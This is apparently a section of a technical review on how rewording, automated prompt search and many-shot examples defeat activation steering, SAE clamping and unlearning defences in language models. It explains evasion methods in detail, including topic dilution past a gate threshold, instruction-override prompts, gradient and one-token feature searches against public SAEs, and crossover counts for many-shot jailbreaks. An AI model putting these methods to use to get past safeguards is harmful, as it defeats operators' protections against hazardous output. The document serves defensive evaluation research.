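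A conditional SAE clamp has no separate gate but can still fail to respond to new wording. If a paraphrase activates other features for the same topic and leaves the selected feature at zero, the clamp changes nothing. This is a realistic possibility because concepts can be split over several features, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Projection has a similar limit if the new wording leads the model to represent the concept outside the chosen direction.

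A user can also evade a gate that depends on the whole input by diluting the topic. The guardrail of Muhamed and colleagues, for example, depends on the share of tokens that activate a selected feature. Suppose that share is 0.4 for a 20-token question. If a user places the question in a story with 180 other tokens, none of which activates a selected feature, the share falls to 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would act on the plain question but not on the story. The operator could calculate the share over short stretches of text instead, but would probably get more false alarms on harmless documents that mention the topic briefly.

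The harm from a missed detection depends on what the operator is protecting. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) steer replies to suspected copiers into styles that make poor training data. They found that this protection vanished when half or fewer of the replies were steered. Occasional misses do little harm in that setting because copying a model takes thousands of replies, but a single miss may be enough to reveal a dangerous fact.

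An edit without a gate avoids such misses, but its side effects on unrelated requests limit how strong it can be.

### Cybersecurity questions in four disguises

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewording on hazard-related knowledge in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. In gemma-2-2b-it, they suppressed one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that responds to text about cyber threats. They made the edit at layer 3, which had given the largest drop in WMDP cybersecurity accuracy of the six layers they tried.

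They then rewrote each cybersecurity question in four styles. One presented the question as a hypothetical case, another asked the model to play a professor helping a student cheat, and a third told the model to ignore all earlier instructions and policies. The fourth put the question into a request for a short story.

For comparison, they tested RMU and a new weight-changing method, SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning (SSPU). SSPU uses the SAE only to guide fine-tuning, so the finished model runs without it. The method trains the model to move its activations on cybersecurity text towards the directions of the features least related to the topic. A penalty discourages weight changes outside the directions of the most related features.

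| Version of gemma-2-2b-it | Original questions | Four rewritten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuppressed | 37.59% | not reported |
| SAE suppression | 29.94% | 33–42% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 25% or less |

The unsuppressed score is low to begin with. On a four-option test, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest is expected to score k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

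By this estimate, the unsuppressed model could answer about 17% of the questions without guessing. SAE suppression reduced the figure to 7%, and the rewritten questions raised it to between 11% and 23%. The estimate is rough because a model may also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

The rise is probably not due to chance. The scores on the original questions match whole numbers of correct answers out of the benchmark's 1,987 cybersecurity questions (747 without suppression and 595 with it). With that many questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Even the smallest rise, from 29.94% to about 33%, is roughly twice the standard error of the difference between two such scores.

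It is much less clear that the rewording undid the suppression. The suppressed model's top score on the rewritten questions, 42%, is higher than the unsuppressed model's 37.59% on the original ones. Cancelling the edit would only return the model to its unsuppressed score on the same text, so the rewriting may have made the questions easier or changed how the model picks an option. If the unsuppressed model would score 50% on the rewritten questions, the edit would still be lowering the score by 8 points, about as much as on the original questions, and the rewording would have recovered nothing. If the unsuppressed model would also score 42%, the edit would have stopped working. Wang and colleagues report no unsuppressed scores on the rewritten questions, so their figures are consistent with both cases. They also don't state the chance level for those questions, which is 25% only if the four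 answer options stayed in place.

The experiment also can't show which of the two failures occurred. The published paper describes the SAE edit as a conditional clamp, which acts only where the feature is active. In the preprint of May 2025, Wang and colleagues describe it as adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, with no condition. Both versions report the same scores. If the preprint is right, the rewording can't have avoided the edit by keeping the feature inactive.

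The side effects fit the preprint's description better. With the edit, the model's score fell from 43.75% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 49.20% to zero on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Its MMLU score fell from 56.83% to 35.79%. A clamp that acts only on text about cyber threats should not affect arithmetic unless the feature also responds to it. So the edit may have damaged the model on every input, and the rewritten questions may simply have been less sensitive to the damage.

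Improved versions of SAE suppression might therefore do better. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, for example, left general knowledge almost intact in earlier tests, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Its gate, which selects the inputs to edit, could also fail in ways that an edit applied to every input can't.

The weight-change results are easier to interpret. SSPU's accuracy stayed at or below 25% in all four styles, while its MMLU score (55.55%) and GSM8K score (42.08%) stayed within two points of the original model's. RMU came close, with accuracy on the rewritten questions 2.83 points higher than SSPU's. In this model, both weight-changing methods held up better under new wording than this SAE edit did. Other wordings might still bring out the knowledge, so these results don't show that either method removed it.

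### Telling the model to ignore its instructions

An instruction override should affect a system prompt and a suppression edit very differently. Wu and colleagues compared the two defences on 20 rules about the form of a reply, such as writing only in Spanish, using capital letters throughout or including hashtags. The operator wanted to prevent the behaviour each rule describes. One defence was a system prompt telling the model to avoid the behaviour. For the other, the researchers trained a steering vector for the behaviour and subtracted a multiple of that vector.

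The simulated user asked for the forbidden behaviour and told the model to disregard any instruction against it. Short programs checked whether the reply followed the rule, and a language model rated its fluency and relevance. The final score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a fluent reply that fully shows the forbidden behaviour scores zero.

| Model | Edited layer | System prompt before the request | Steering vector |
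|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.774 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt did worse as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Steering did not decline steadily with size, but its performance depended heavily on the layer. At the deeper layers of the two Gemma-2 models, it scored below the system prompt.

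Placing the system prompt after the user's request did not help, and this version scored only 0.135 on the 27-billion-parameter model. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the user tells the model to ignore the instructions that follow, which may explain why the later position was worse. An attack written against earlier instructions might change which position works better.

Without an attack, whether prompting or steering works better depends on what the operator wants to suppress. Prompting did better in the suppression test described earlier, which used everyday concepts such as gambling terms. On the 20 rules, steering did better with the 27-billion-parameter model.

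| Test on Gemma-3-27B | System prompt before the request | System prompt after it | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 everyday concepts, no override | 1.258 | not tested | 1.031 |
| 20 rules, no override | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.960 |
| 20 rules, with override | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Comparing the first and last rows would exaggerate the effect of the attack, because the concepts also changed. Between the second and third rows, which use the same rules, the override lowered steering's score by about 24% and the earlier system prompt's by about 64%. The second row somewhat overstates steering's performance, because Wu and colleagues used that test to choose the steering strength. The difference under attack is still large, which supports the argument that editing activations leaves the user no instruction to contradict.

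A score of 0.734 is still far from complete suppression. It could mean that 37% of replies were perfect and the rest scored zero, or that most replies were partly successful. Wu and colleagues' results on the 12-billion-parameter model varied widely between rules. Steering worked well against replies in a particular language, emojis and exclamation marks, but less well against the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks. The researchers suggest that training gets a clearer signal from behaviours the model seldom shows unprompted.

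Wu and colleagues applied the edit whatever the request said, so a gate can't explain the failures. When the forbidden behaviour still appeared, the edit was too weak or aimed in the wrong direction. The request may have made this more likely, because asking for capital letters, sometimes while writing in capitals, could strengthen the signal that the vector is meant to cancel.

The test provides limited evidence about hazardous knowledge. All 20 rules concern the form of a reply, so a failure means that the model used a forbidden style, not that it disclosed hazardous facts. The attack was also designed to defeat a system prompt, not steering. Wu and colleagues' second attack tests the edit in a different way, by filling the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour.

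### Features that carry over to new wordings

Assogba and colleagues studied how an operator who has seen some disguised requests might stop others too. Their defence, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), tries to cancel a jailbreak's effect on the model's activations. It is meant to make the model refuse again, not to suppress a body of knowledge.

The method begins with pairs of prompts. One contains a harmful request alone, and the other contains the same request inside a jailbreak template. The researchers compare SAE features only on the tokens of the request, which appear in both:

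d = (mean feature values on the request alone) − (mean feature values on the same tokens inside the template)

If a feature averages 2.0 on the plain request and 0.5 on the same words inside a template, the difference d is 1.5. The template has weakened that feature, so the defence strengthens it. Assogba and colleagues average d over all pairs, keep the features whose change passes a statistical test, and rank them by how large the typical change is relative to its spread. While the model runs, the defence shifts each of the top features by a multiple of its average d.

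CC-Delta can learn only from wrapper attacks, because its comparison needs the exact request in both prompts. Assogba and colleagues used five templates and 2,020 pairs of prompts. They then tested the defence on thirteen attacks, including one template held out from training and several attacks that rewrote the request. They ran the test on four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

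The features chosen from the five templates also worked against rewritten requests. In all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better on unseen attacks than applying an average shift directly to the activations did. The advantage was especially large in Llama-3.1-8B. CC-Delta also kept its advantage against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites a request up to twenty times, using the target model's replies to improve the next attempt.

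Assogba and colleagues also tested on Llama which parts of the method mattered. The balance between safety and usefulness worsened when they stopped matching tokens or skipped the statistical test. Without either step, the defence made the model safe but barely useful. Matching tokens did not fix the version that worked directly on activations, where stronger steering no longer improved safety.

Good protection usually required tens or hundreds of features. This is a concern for methods that suppress a topic through one or a few features, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. If different wordings spread their effects over many features, a few features chosen from one style of text may miss much of what another style changes.

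As safety rose, the models became worse at following ordinary instructions, roughly linearly, while their MMLU scores changed much less. CC-Delta applies the same shift to every input, so no wording can avoid it, but the shift also worsens responses to harmless requests.

The defence also relies on the model's existing refusal training. It tries to make the later layers process a disguised request more like the plain one, which helps only if the model would refuse the plain one. An operator who wants to suppress knowledge would first have to make the plain request fail. The matching procedure might still help with that. For example, an operator could compare plain and reworded questions about a topic and select features that respond to both. Assogba and colleagues did not test this.

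### The contest in reverse

Resistance to rewording can have drawbacks, as an experiment on the opposite situation shows. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used steering to add a concept while the user's request told the model to leave it out, so the user was trying to suppress what the operator wanted expressed. The experiment bears on concept suppression only by symmetry, because in both cases the request and the edit push the model in opposite directions.

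Bao and colleagues compared two kinds of steering vector. The usual kind changes the activation of every token in the prompt and the reply, while the new kind changes the activations of only a few prompt tokens, in most tests the first two and last two. The change still affects later tokens because attention lets them draw on what the model computed for the edited ones. A language model wrote the attacks by taking ordinary requests and adding a demand to avoid the concept. The researchers tested 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B.

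Operator prompts asking for the concept were the easiest defence to override, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' result. Steering every token at full strength was the hardest to override, but it lowered accuracy on a short version of GSM8K by 68 to 90 percentage points, compared with 18 to 29 points for prompt-only steering. Bao and colleagues also tried steering every token at 80% and 50% strength, but this did not resolve the conflict between resisting the attack and keeping the model useful. Prompt-only steering gave a better balance, though it resisted the attack less than the strongest vectors applied to every token.

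Editing only the prompt would appeal to an operator who suppresses a concept because it does much less damage, but a user might defeat it with a long framing. Tests without any attack scored how well models worked in an added concept while still doing the task. On mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompt-only vectors scored lower than full-sequence vectors on the two Gemma models (0.39 against 0.70 on the smaller one). On Qwen2.5-32B they scored higher (1.08 against 0.90), partly because full-sequence steering made the replies worse.

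Suppressing a concept is also harder than adding one because suppression has to hold through the whole reply, while steering that adds a concept can succeed with one clear mention. A user who gets one useful sentence about the suppressed concept may have what they wanted. An edit applied only to the prompt would still have to work hundreds of tokens later, after the model has begun to build on its own text.

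## Prompts found by automated search

An automated search tries a prompt on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next prompt. It can therefore find weaknesses that a fixed list of rewordings may miss, because whoever wrote the list chose its prompts without seeing how the defence responds.

*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a steering defence for AI agents that read text containing hidden instructions, and one of its experiments suggests how much the feedback adds. The attack repeatedly rewrote each hidden instruction and tested it on the running, defended agent. Its success score reached 0.175, but the unmodified starting texts scored 0.147, so the search added only 0.028. Against the two strongest rival defences, the search added about 0.07.

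The search has to run on the edited model, because the edit may create new weaknesses. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models for harmless purposes, such as writing JSON, made them easier to jailbreak.

### How the searches work and what access they need

Gradient search changes individual tokens. The attacker picks a text for the model to produce, such as the opening of a helpful answer, and measures how unlikely the model is to produce it:

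loss = −log p(target text | request + added tokens)

The search uses the gradient of this loss to estimate which token replacements would lower it, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights and the details of the edit to compute the gradient.

Another language model can run the search instead, as in the PAIR attack described earlier. The attacker then needs only a text box.

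Reinforcement learning trains the prompt-writing model rather than refining a single prompt. Each prompt that weakens the defence earns a reward, and training makes similar prompts more likely. This attack also requires access only to the defended model's replies, but it may need thousands of them.

A soft prompt is made of soft tokens, the freely adjustable input vectors used in the audit experiments described earlier. Soft tokens can't be typed into a chat window, so an attacker needs the model's weights and a way to insert vectors. Because soft tokens can make a model produce text it never learned, they are better for testing its behaviour than its knowledge.

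### AlphaSteer under gradient search

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested a steering defence against a gradient search with full access to the steering. AlphaSteer makes a model refuse harmful requests and leaves its knowledge in place. Adding a refusal vector r to every activation would do this too, but the model would also refuse many harmless requests. AlphaSteer therefore computes the added vector from the activation itself:

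h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones. They collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts, find the directions in which these activations have almost no component, and make Δ act only on those directions. They then fit Δ to produce r on 2,000 harmful prompts.

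Suppose that harmless activations all lie along the first of two axes, and that Δ maps an activation (x, y) to (y/4)r, where r is the refusal vector. With λ = 1, the activation (3, 0) stays the same, (3, 2) receives half of the refusal vector and (3, 4) receives all of it. Because the amount added grows with y, an attacker who wants to avoid it needs a harmful request whose activation has a small y.

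The table shows how often three versions of Llama-3.1-8B withstood gradient-search attacks. The first column of results comes from a fixed set of attack prompts, and the second comes from a new 200-step search against each version.

| Version | Fixed set | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 58% | 57.5% |
| Refusal vector added to every input | 100% | 79.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% |

The single refusal vector appeared to work perfectly until the search targeted it. With this vector, the model also answered only 4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% for the plain model and 91.2% with AlphaSteer. So a search can find prompts that get past even a model that refuses nearly every sensitive question.

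The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test of 200 prompts. If the test was that size, the search broke the single vector on 41 prompts and AlphaSteer on 9, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### Whether 200 steps is a strong attack

The search failed on 57.5% of prompts even when the model had no steering to overcome, which suggests that the search was fairly weak. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) ran a longer search of the same kind, with 500 steps, on the plain Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on 49.5% of prompts, compared with 42.5% in the AlphaSteer test, and reached a loss of about 0.82, compared with 1.28. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests.

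Running a search for more steps can raise its success rate considerably. Saiyed and colleagues extended some searches from 500 to 1,500 steps. When they searched on a defended version of Llama and tried the prompts on the plain model, the success rate rose from 24% to 64%. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose only from 32% to 38%.

One attack from a fixed list, writing requests in code, seems to have worked better against AlphaSteer than the search did. AlphaSteer withstood only 63% of these requests according to the language model that judged the replies, but 100% according to a second judge. The second judge also gave the plain model 100% on these requests, while the first gave it zero, so the result depends as much on the judges as on the defence.

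AlphaSteer's safety margin may also be narrow. Against an attack that scrambles a request's characters, AlphaSteer succeeded 99% of the time at its default strength of 0.5, but only 2% at 0.4. The edit adds λΔh, where λ is the strength, so a prompt that shrinks Δh by a fifth has roughly the same effect as lowering the strength from 0.5 to 0.4. A stronger search could look for such prompts by rewarding both a small Δh and the target text.

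The test is good evidence that AlphaSteer resists search better than a single vector does when the attacker puts equal effort into both. The 95.5% figure is much weaker evidence of how AlphaSteer would perform against an attacker who searched for longer or designed the search around Δ.

### A sparse autoencoder with nothing clamped

As a defence, Saiyed and colleagues inserted an SAE at one layer and passed only its reconstruction to the later layers. They did not clamp any features to suppress a concept. Across six models, the median success rate of gradient search fell from 55.0% to 19.05%.

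An operator who adds the reconstruction residual back, as is usual when clamping, would not get this protection, because adding it back restores the original activation when nothing is clamped. The protection must therefore come from what the SAE fails to reproduce. Results for different SAEs in Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. Prompts found by searching on the plain model succeeded 0.9% of the time against an SAE with about 11 active features per token, and 21.2% of the time against one with about 310.

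The results for individual models depend on where the search ran. All figures in the table are rates of attack success.

| Model | Plain model, searched directly | SAE version, prompts from plain model | SAE version, searched directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
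| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

For Gemma-2-9B, a test that reused prompts from the plain model would have made the defence look four times as strong as it was. On the two Llama models, however, direct search did worse than reused prompts. An attacker with full access could use either set, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the risk.

For Llama-3.1-8B, even the higher figure is too low. The SAE version gave harmful answers to 26.1% of requests with no added tokens, so the search had made the requests less effective. Because the search failed, its result isn't evidence that the defence worked.

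Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE restricts which prompts can work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE made the gradients at successive search steps more similar (average cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80), and the search ended with a higher loss. Both results would also appear if working prompts still existed but the search got stuck before finding them.

A search that doesn't use gradients could help settle this. Saiyed and colleagues ran one, called BEAST, and its median success rate fell from 19.35% to 9.7% with the SAE. But BEAST was a poor attack even on the plain models, where its prompts succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for the same kind of request with nothing added.

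The SAE's benefit against ready-made jailbreak prompts, which need no access to the weights, depended on the judge. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with the SAE according to one judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to a second, but did not improve according to a third.

### Switching features on and off with one token

A conditional clamp does nothing while its features stay inactive, so a search can try to switch them off without changing the topic.

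Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted gradient search to change features instead of replies. The search could replace or add only one token, and it ran for only 10 rounds when targeting individual features. In Gemma-2-9B, it could switch more than 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off.

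A feature can switch off even when the activation has changed little. Some SAEs keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. If a feature ranks just inside the top k, a small rise in the features ranked just below it can push it out, even if its own value before the cut barely changes.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's ordinary activations to test whether these still carried information about the topic. The classifiers detected broad concepts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the one-token changes, their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The activations still carried the broad topic after the SAE features had changed, which is what someone attacking a conditional clamp would want.

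The experiment did not defeat a clamp. It measured the features at the end of short texts, but a clamp checks every token, so a user would have to keep the chosen features off throughout the prompt and the reply. A clamp that monitors many features would be harder to avoid than one that monitors a single feature. The search also failed to activate the least active features, probably because some SAE features never become active on any input.

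Ordinary rewording had a weaker effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the most active features changed, but none of the selected features switched on or off. A user is therefore unlikely to switch off a particular feature by accident. A deliberate search needs gradients through both the model and the SAE, but both are public for Gemma-2. If an operator relied on the public SAE, a user could run the search at home and enter the resulting prompt into the operator's service.

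### A control channel that the text cannot write to

The defences above all depend on activations that the user's text helps to produce. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a model from scratch with a separate input for control. They explain the idea with a model that has learned from two kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the kind of text, an ordinary model in effect computes

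p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. The user writes part of the context, and so can shift the model's estimate of f. Suppose a concept appears with probability 0.9 under one value of f and 0.1 under the other. If the user's text lowers the probability of the first value from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of the concept falls from 0.74 to 0.26. If the operator supplies f directly, that route closes. The context can still affect the first factor, so the user keeps some influence.

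The resulting model, MANCELLE-3B, has about three billion parameters. To train it, Castillo and colleagues divided documents into short segments and used another model's SAE to record which features each segment activated. They grouped these features into 844 units. During training, an encoder received units describing the next segment, and the part of the model that predicts text could read the encoder's output but not change it. The units contained information about the next segment that the earlier text did not, so the model learned to rely on them.

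When the model is in use, the next segment doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts its own units and the operator blends in the units for a chosen concept. The user can still influence the predicted units indirectly through the prompt.

Castillo and colleagues tested the model by adding 50 concepts to replies to unrelated requests. The attacker appended text or vectors meant to remove a concept. As in the experiment by Bao and colleagues, the attacker was trying to suppress something that the defender wanted expressed.

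Three attacks targeted the input. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight versions of the added text for each concept. The second used reinforcement learning to train a separate three-billion-parameter attacker for each combination of concept and defence. Training took 40 steps, each of which tried 16 prompts on five requests, for a total of 3,200 replies. Prompts that made the reply incoherent received no reward. The third attack used a soft prompt of four vectors and was tested on requests not used in the search.

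A judge scored each concept's presence from 0 to 2. For the trained attacker, Castillo and colleagues counted only concepts that the defence had clearly added, with a score of at least 1 and acceptable fluency. They considered a concept broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5.

| Steering method | Score before and after language-model search | Concepts broken by trained attacker | Score before and after soft prompt |
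|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, units from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 2 of 37 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| MANCELLE-3B, units from a description | 1.16 → 1.02 | 1 of 33 | 1.21 → 0.97 |
| Prompt, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.24 → 0.32 | 37 of 39 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| Prompt, SmolLM3-3B | 1.22 → 0.24 | 36 of 38 | 1.22 → 0.41 |
| Prompt after extra training, Pythia-2.8B | 1.66 → 1.41 | 21 of 47 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Difference of means, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 → 0.73 | 6 of 12 | 0.89 → 0.59 |

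The trained attacker broke 95% of the concepts that a prompt had added to Qwen's replies, but hardly any of those added through the control channel. Its success rate against ordinary activation steering was in between, though steering had clearly added only 12 of the 50 concepts.

The Pythia model with extra training learned from the same steered conversations as MANCELLE-3B, but only after pretraining and only through its prompt. It kept the highest score under the language-model search, but the trained attacker broke suppression for nearly half its concepts, and the soft prompt cut its score by two-thirds. A test that stopped after eight proposals would have ranked it above the control channel.

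The soft prompt exposed a weakness in the channel that typed text did not. Each token in MANCELLE-3B also supplies vectors to 14 of the model's layers, and when the soft prompt could set those vectors freely, only 28% of the concept score remained. This attack needed values far outside the range of real tokens. An attack limited to mixtures of real tokens left about 90% of the score. Direct attacks on the activations weakened the channel about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

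These attacks tested only concepts that the operator had added, although the channel can also take units that mark a concept as absent. The results are therefore limited evidence about suppression, which has to hold through the whole reply. The added concepts were mostly themes, such as terms related to electrical circuits, and a user who asks for a suppressed fact may put more pressure on the channel than one who asks the model to drop a theme.

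The model's size is another reason for caution. MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.0%. A weak model may resist an attacker's instructions only because it follows instructions badly. Castillo and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of their 400-million-parameter models, which all resisted the language-model search about equally well.

MANCELLE-3B's limited ability probably doesn't explain the main result. The model scored 1.79 out of 2 for addressing the user's request while steered. The Pythia model, which scored only 38.6% on MMLU before the extra training, lost far more concepts to the trained attacker. But Wu and colleagues found that system prompts became easier to override as models grew, and nobody has yet tested whether a control channel holds up better in a large model.

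An operator also can't add the channel to an existing model, because the model has to learn to use it during pretraining. Castillo and colleagues trained on the same documents many times, which kept labelling to between 5% and 10% of their computing budget. They estimate that labelling enough text to use each document only once would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

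## Examples placed in the prompt

A user can try to undo suppression by putting examples of the suppressed behaviour in the prompt, before the request. If an operator has stopped a model from writing French, the user might supply a dozen English questions with French answers, then ask one more question in English. Language models tend to continue such patterns, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. The user doesn't need to change the model's weights, only to send it a long message.

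*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains in-context learning as activating the right part of the knowledge in a model's parameters. In its example, a prompt pairs English nouns with their French translations and ends with "cheese", and the model should answer "fromage". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from the parameters. The examples only show the model which task to perform.

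Examples can undo suppression in the same way. The operator's edit makes a behaviour less likely, and each example makes it more likely again. Whether the suppression holds depends on how these two effects combine.

### How examples and steering combine

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose an equation for this. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the text: c, that the behaviour fits, and c′, that it does not. The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the log odds after the model has read a text x:

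log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term, b, is the model's tendency, in log odds, to show the behaviour before it has seen any examples. It is negative for a behaviour that the model seldom shows. A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and −4 to about 2%.

The second term is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, this evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier research found that later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The sum of N such contributions is approximately

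1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α) ≈ N^(1−α) / (1−α)

The total evidence is therefore γN^(1−α), where γ collects the constants.

Steering adds one more term. If the model represents the concept linearly, the log odds are a constant plus w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Steering replaces h with h + m d, where d is the concept direction and m is the strength, which is negative for suppression. This changes the log odds by m(w·d), whatever the text. Writing a for w·d gives the full equation:

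log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The crossover N* is the number of examples that brings the log odds to zero, so that the model is as likely to show the behaviour as not:

γ(N*)^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples supply evidence equal to the square root of N. Without suppression, the crossover is at 4² = 16 examples. If suppression contributes another −4, the evidence has to reach 8, and the crossover rises to 8² = 64 examples.

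| Examples | Probability without suppression | Probability with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 88% |

With 16 examples in the prompt, the suppressed model shows the behaviour in fewer than 2% of replies, but with 100 examples it does so in most replies. A tester who stopped at 16 might conclude that the suppression worked.

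How much protection the operator gains depends on α. Doubling the deficit multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is 2 when α is 0, 4 when it is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.75. But under the equation, the evidence can grow without limit. To keep the probability below 50% against 10,000 examples, the suppression in this illustration would have to contribute less than −96, or 24 times as much as before. Suppression that strong would damage the model, and a user can keep adding examples until the prompt reaches its maximum length.

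### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Their questions came from research on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of forbidden behaviour. Each question was whether the model would say a given statement. Each example paired a question with the yes-or-no answer that one of five personas would give: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist or one of two kinds of nihilist.

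The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered with a difference-of-means vector at one layer. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly assembled prompts. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths and predicted the results there from the rest.

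The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. This may overstate the equation's accuracy, because the model adopted the personas after relatively few examples and many of the probabilities were close to 1. The crossover, the point where the behaviour takes over, is harder to predict, but the correlation for it was still 0.97. The crossover correlation was 0.91 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 with Gemma-2-9B.

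The equation also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities. This larger model began to match the personas after a few examples, whereas the smaller ones often needed more. If larger models generally respond after fewer examples, suppression that is strong enough for a small model may be too weak for a large one.

In one test that went beyond yes-or-no questions, the model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples switched the meanings of the labels. The equation predicted the results well (correlation 0.96), though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. The model had to learn this arbitrary rule from the prompt, so examples can teach something new and still produce the same curve. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a suppressed model had kept the behaviour in its weights.

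The equation works only within a limited range of steering strengths, which in Llama-3.1-8B was −3 to 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. Beyond that range, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, however many examples the prompt contained. An operator who pushes suppression too far could therefore raise a behaviour from 2% to 50%. On a yes-or-no test, the suppressed behaviour would seem to have returned, when the model would only have stopped distinguishing between the two answers.

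The equation may not fit other models at all. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on some personas. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, so a particular set of examples may work earlier or later than it predicts. The answers in these tests were single labels, not full replies.

### Why projection and clamping behave differently

Bigelow and colleagues tested only one way of steering, adding or subtracting a fixed vector. Their equation relies on this, because a·m has to stay the same however many examples the prompt contains. Projection and clamping make a change that depends on the activation, which the examples alter.

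To see the difference, split the log odds into a part that depends on the concept direction u and a remainder r:

log odds = k(u·h) + r

Here k is the weight the model gives to the direction. Suppose a run of examples raises the concept component u·h from 3 to 9. The table shows this component after each edit, assuming for the clamp that a single SAE feature accounts for the whole component.

| Edit | Without examples | With examples |
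|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Subtraction of 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp at −5 | −5 | −5 |

Subtraction leaves the whole increase of 6 in place. The other edits remove it, so more examples of the same kind would not help the user along this direction. The equation does cover Assogba and colleagues' defence because, although that defence uses an SAE, it adds the same vector to every input.

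Examples can still overcome projection or clamping if they also raise r, because the edit doesn't remove that evidence. Suppose a quarter of the evidence in the earlier illustration lies outside u, and the log odds still start at −4 after projection. The crossover is then (4 / 0.25)² = 256 examples. If all the evidence lay along u, there would be no crossover. Calculating the true number requires measuring how much of the evidence lies outside u.

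Projection could also make a behaviour more likely when the prompt contains few or no examples. If the model seldom shows the behaviour, its component along u may be negative, and projection would raise it to zero.

Later layers provide another way to bypass an edit at one layer, because their attention can read the examples again. The best direction may also depend on the prompt. On the psychopathy questions, Bigelow and colleagues found that a steering vector computed with one example in the prompt differed sharply from a vector computed with none. An operator who finds a direction using questions without examples may therefore remove less of the concept when a prompt is full of them.

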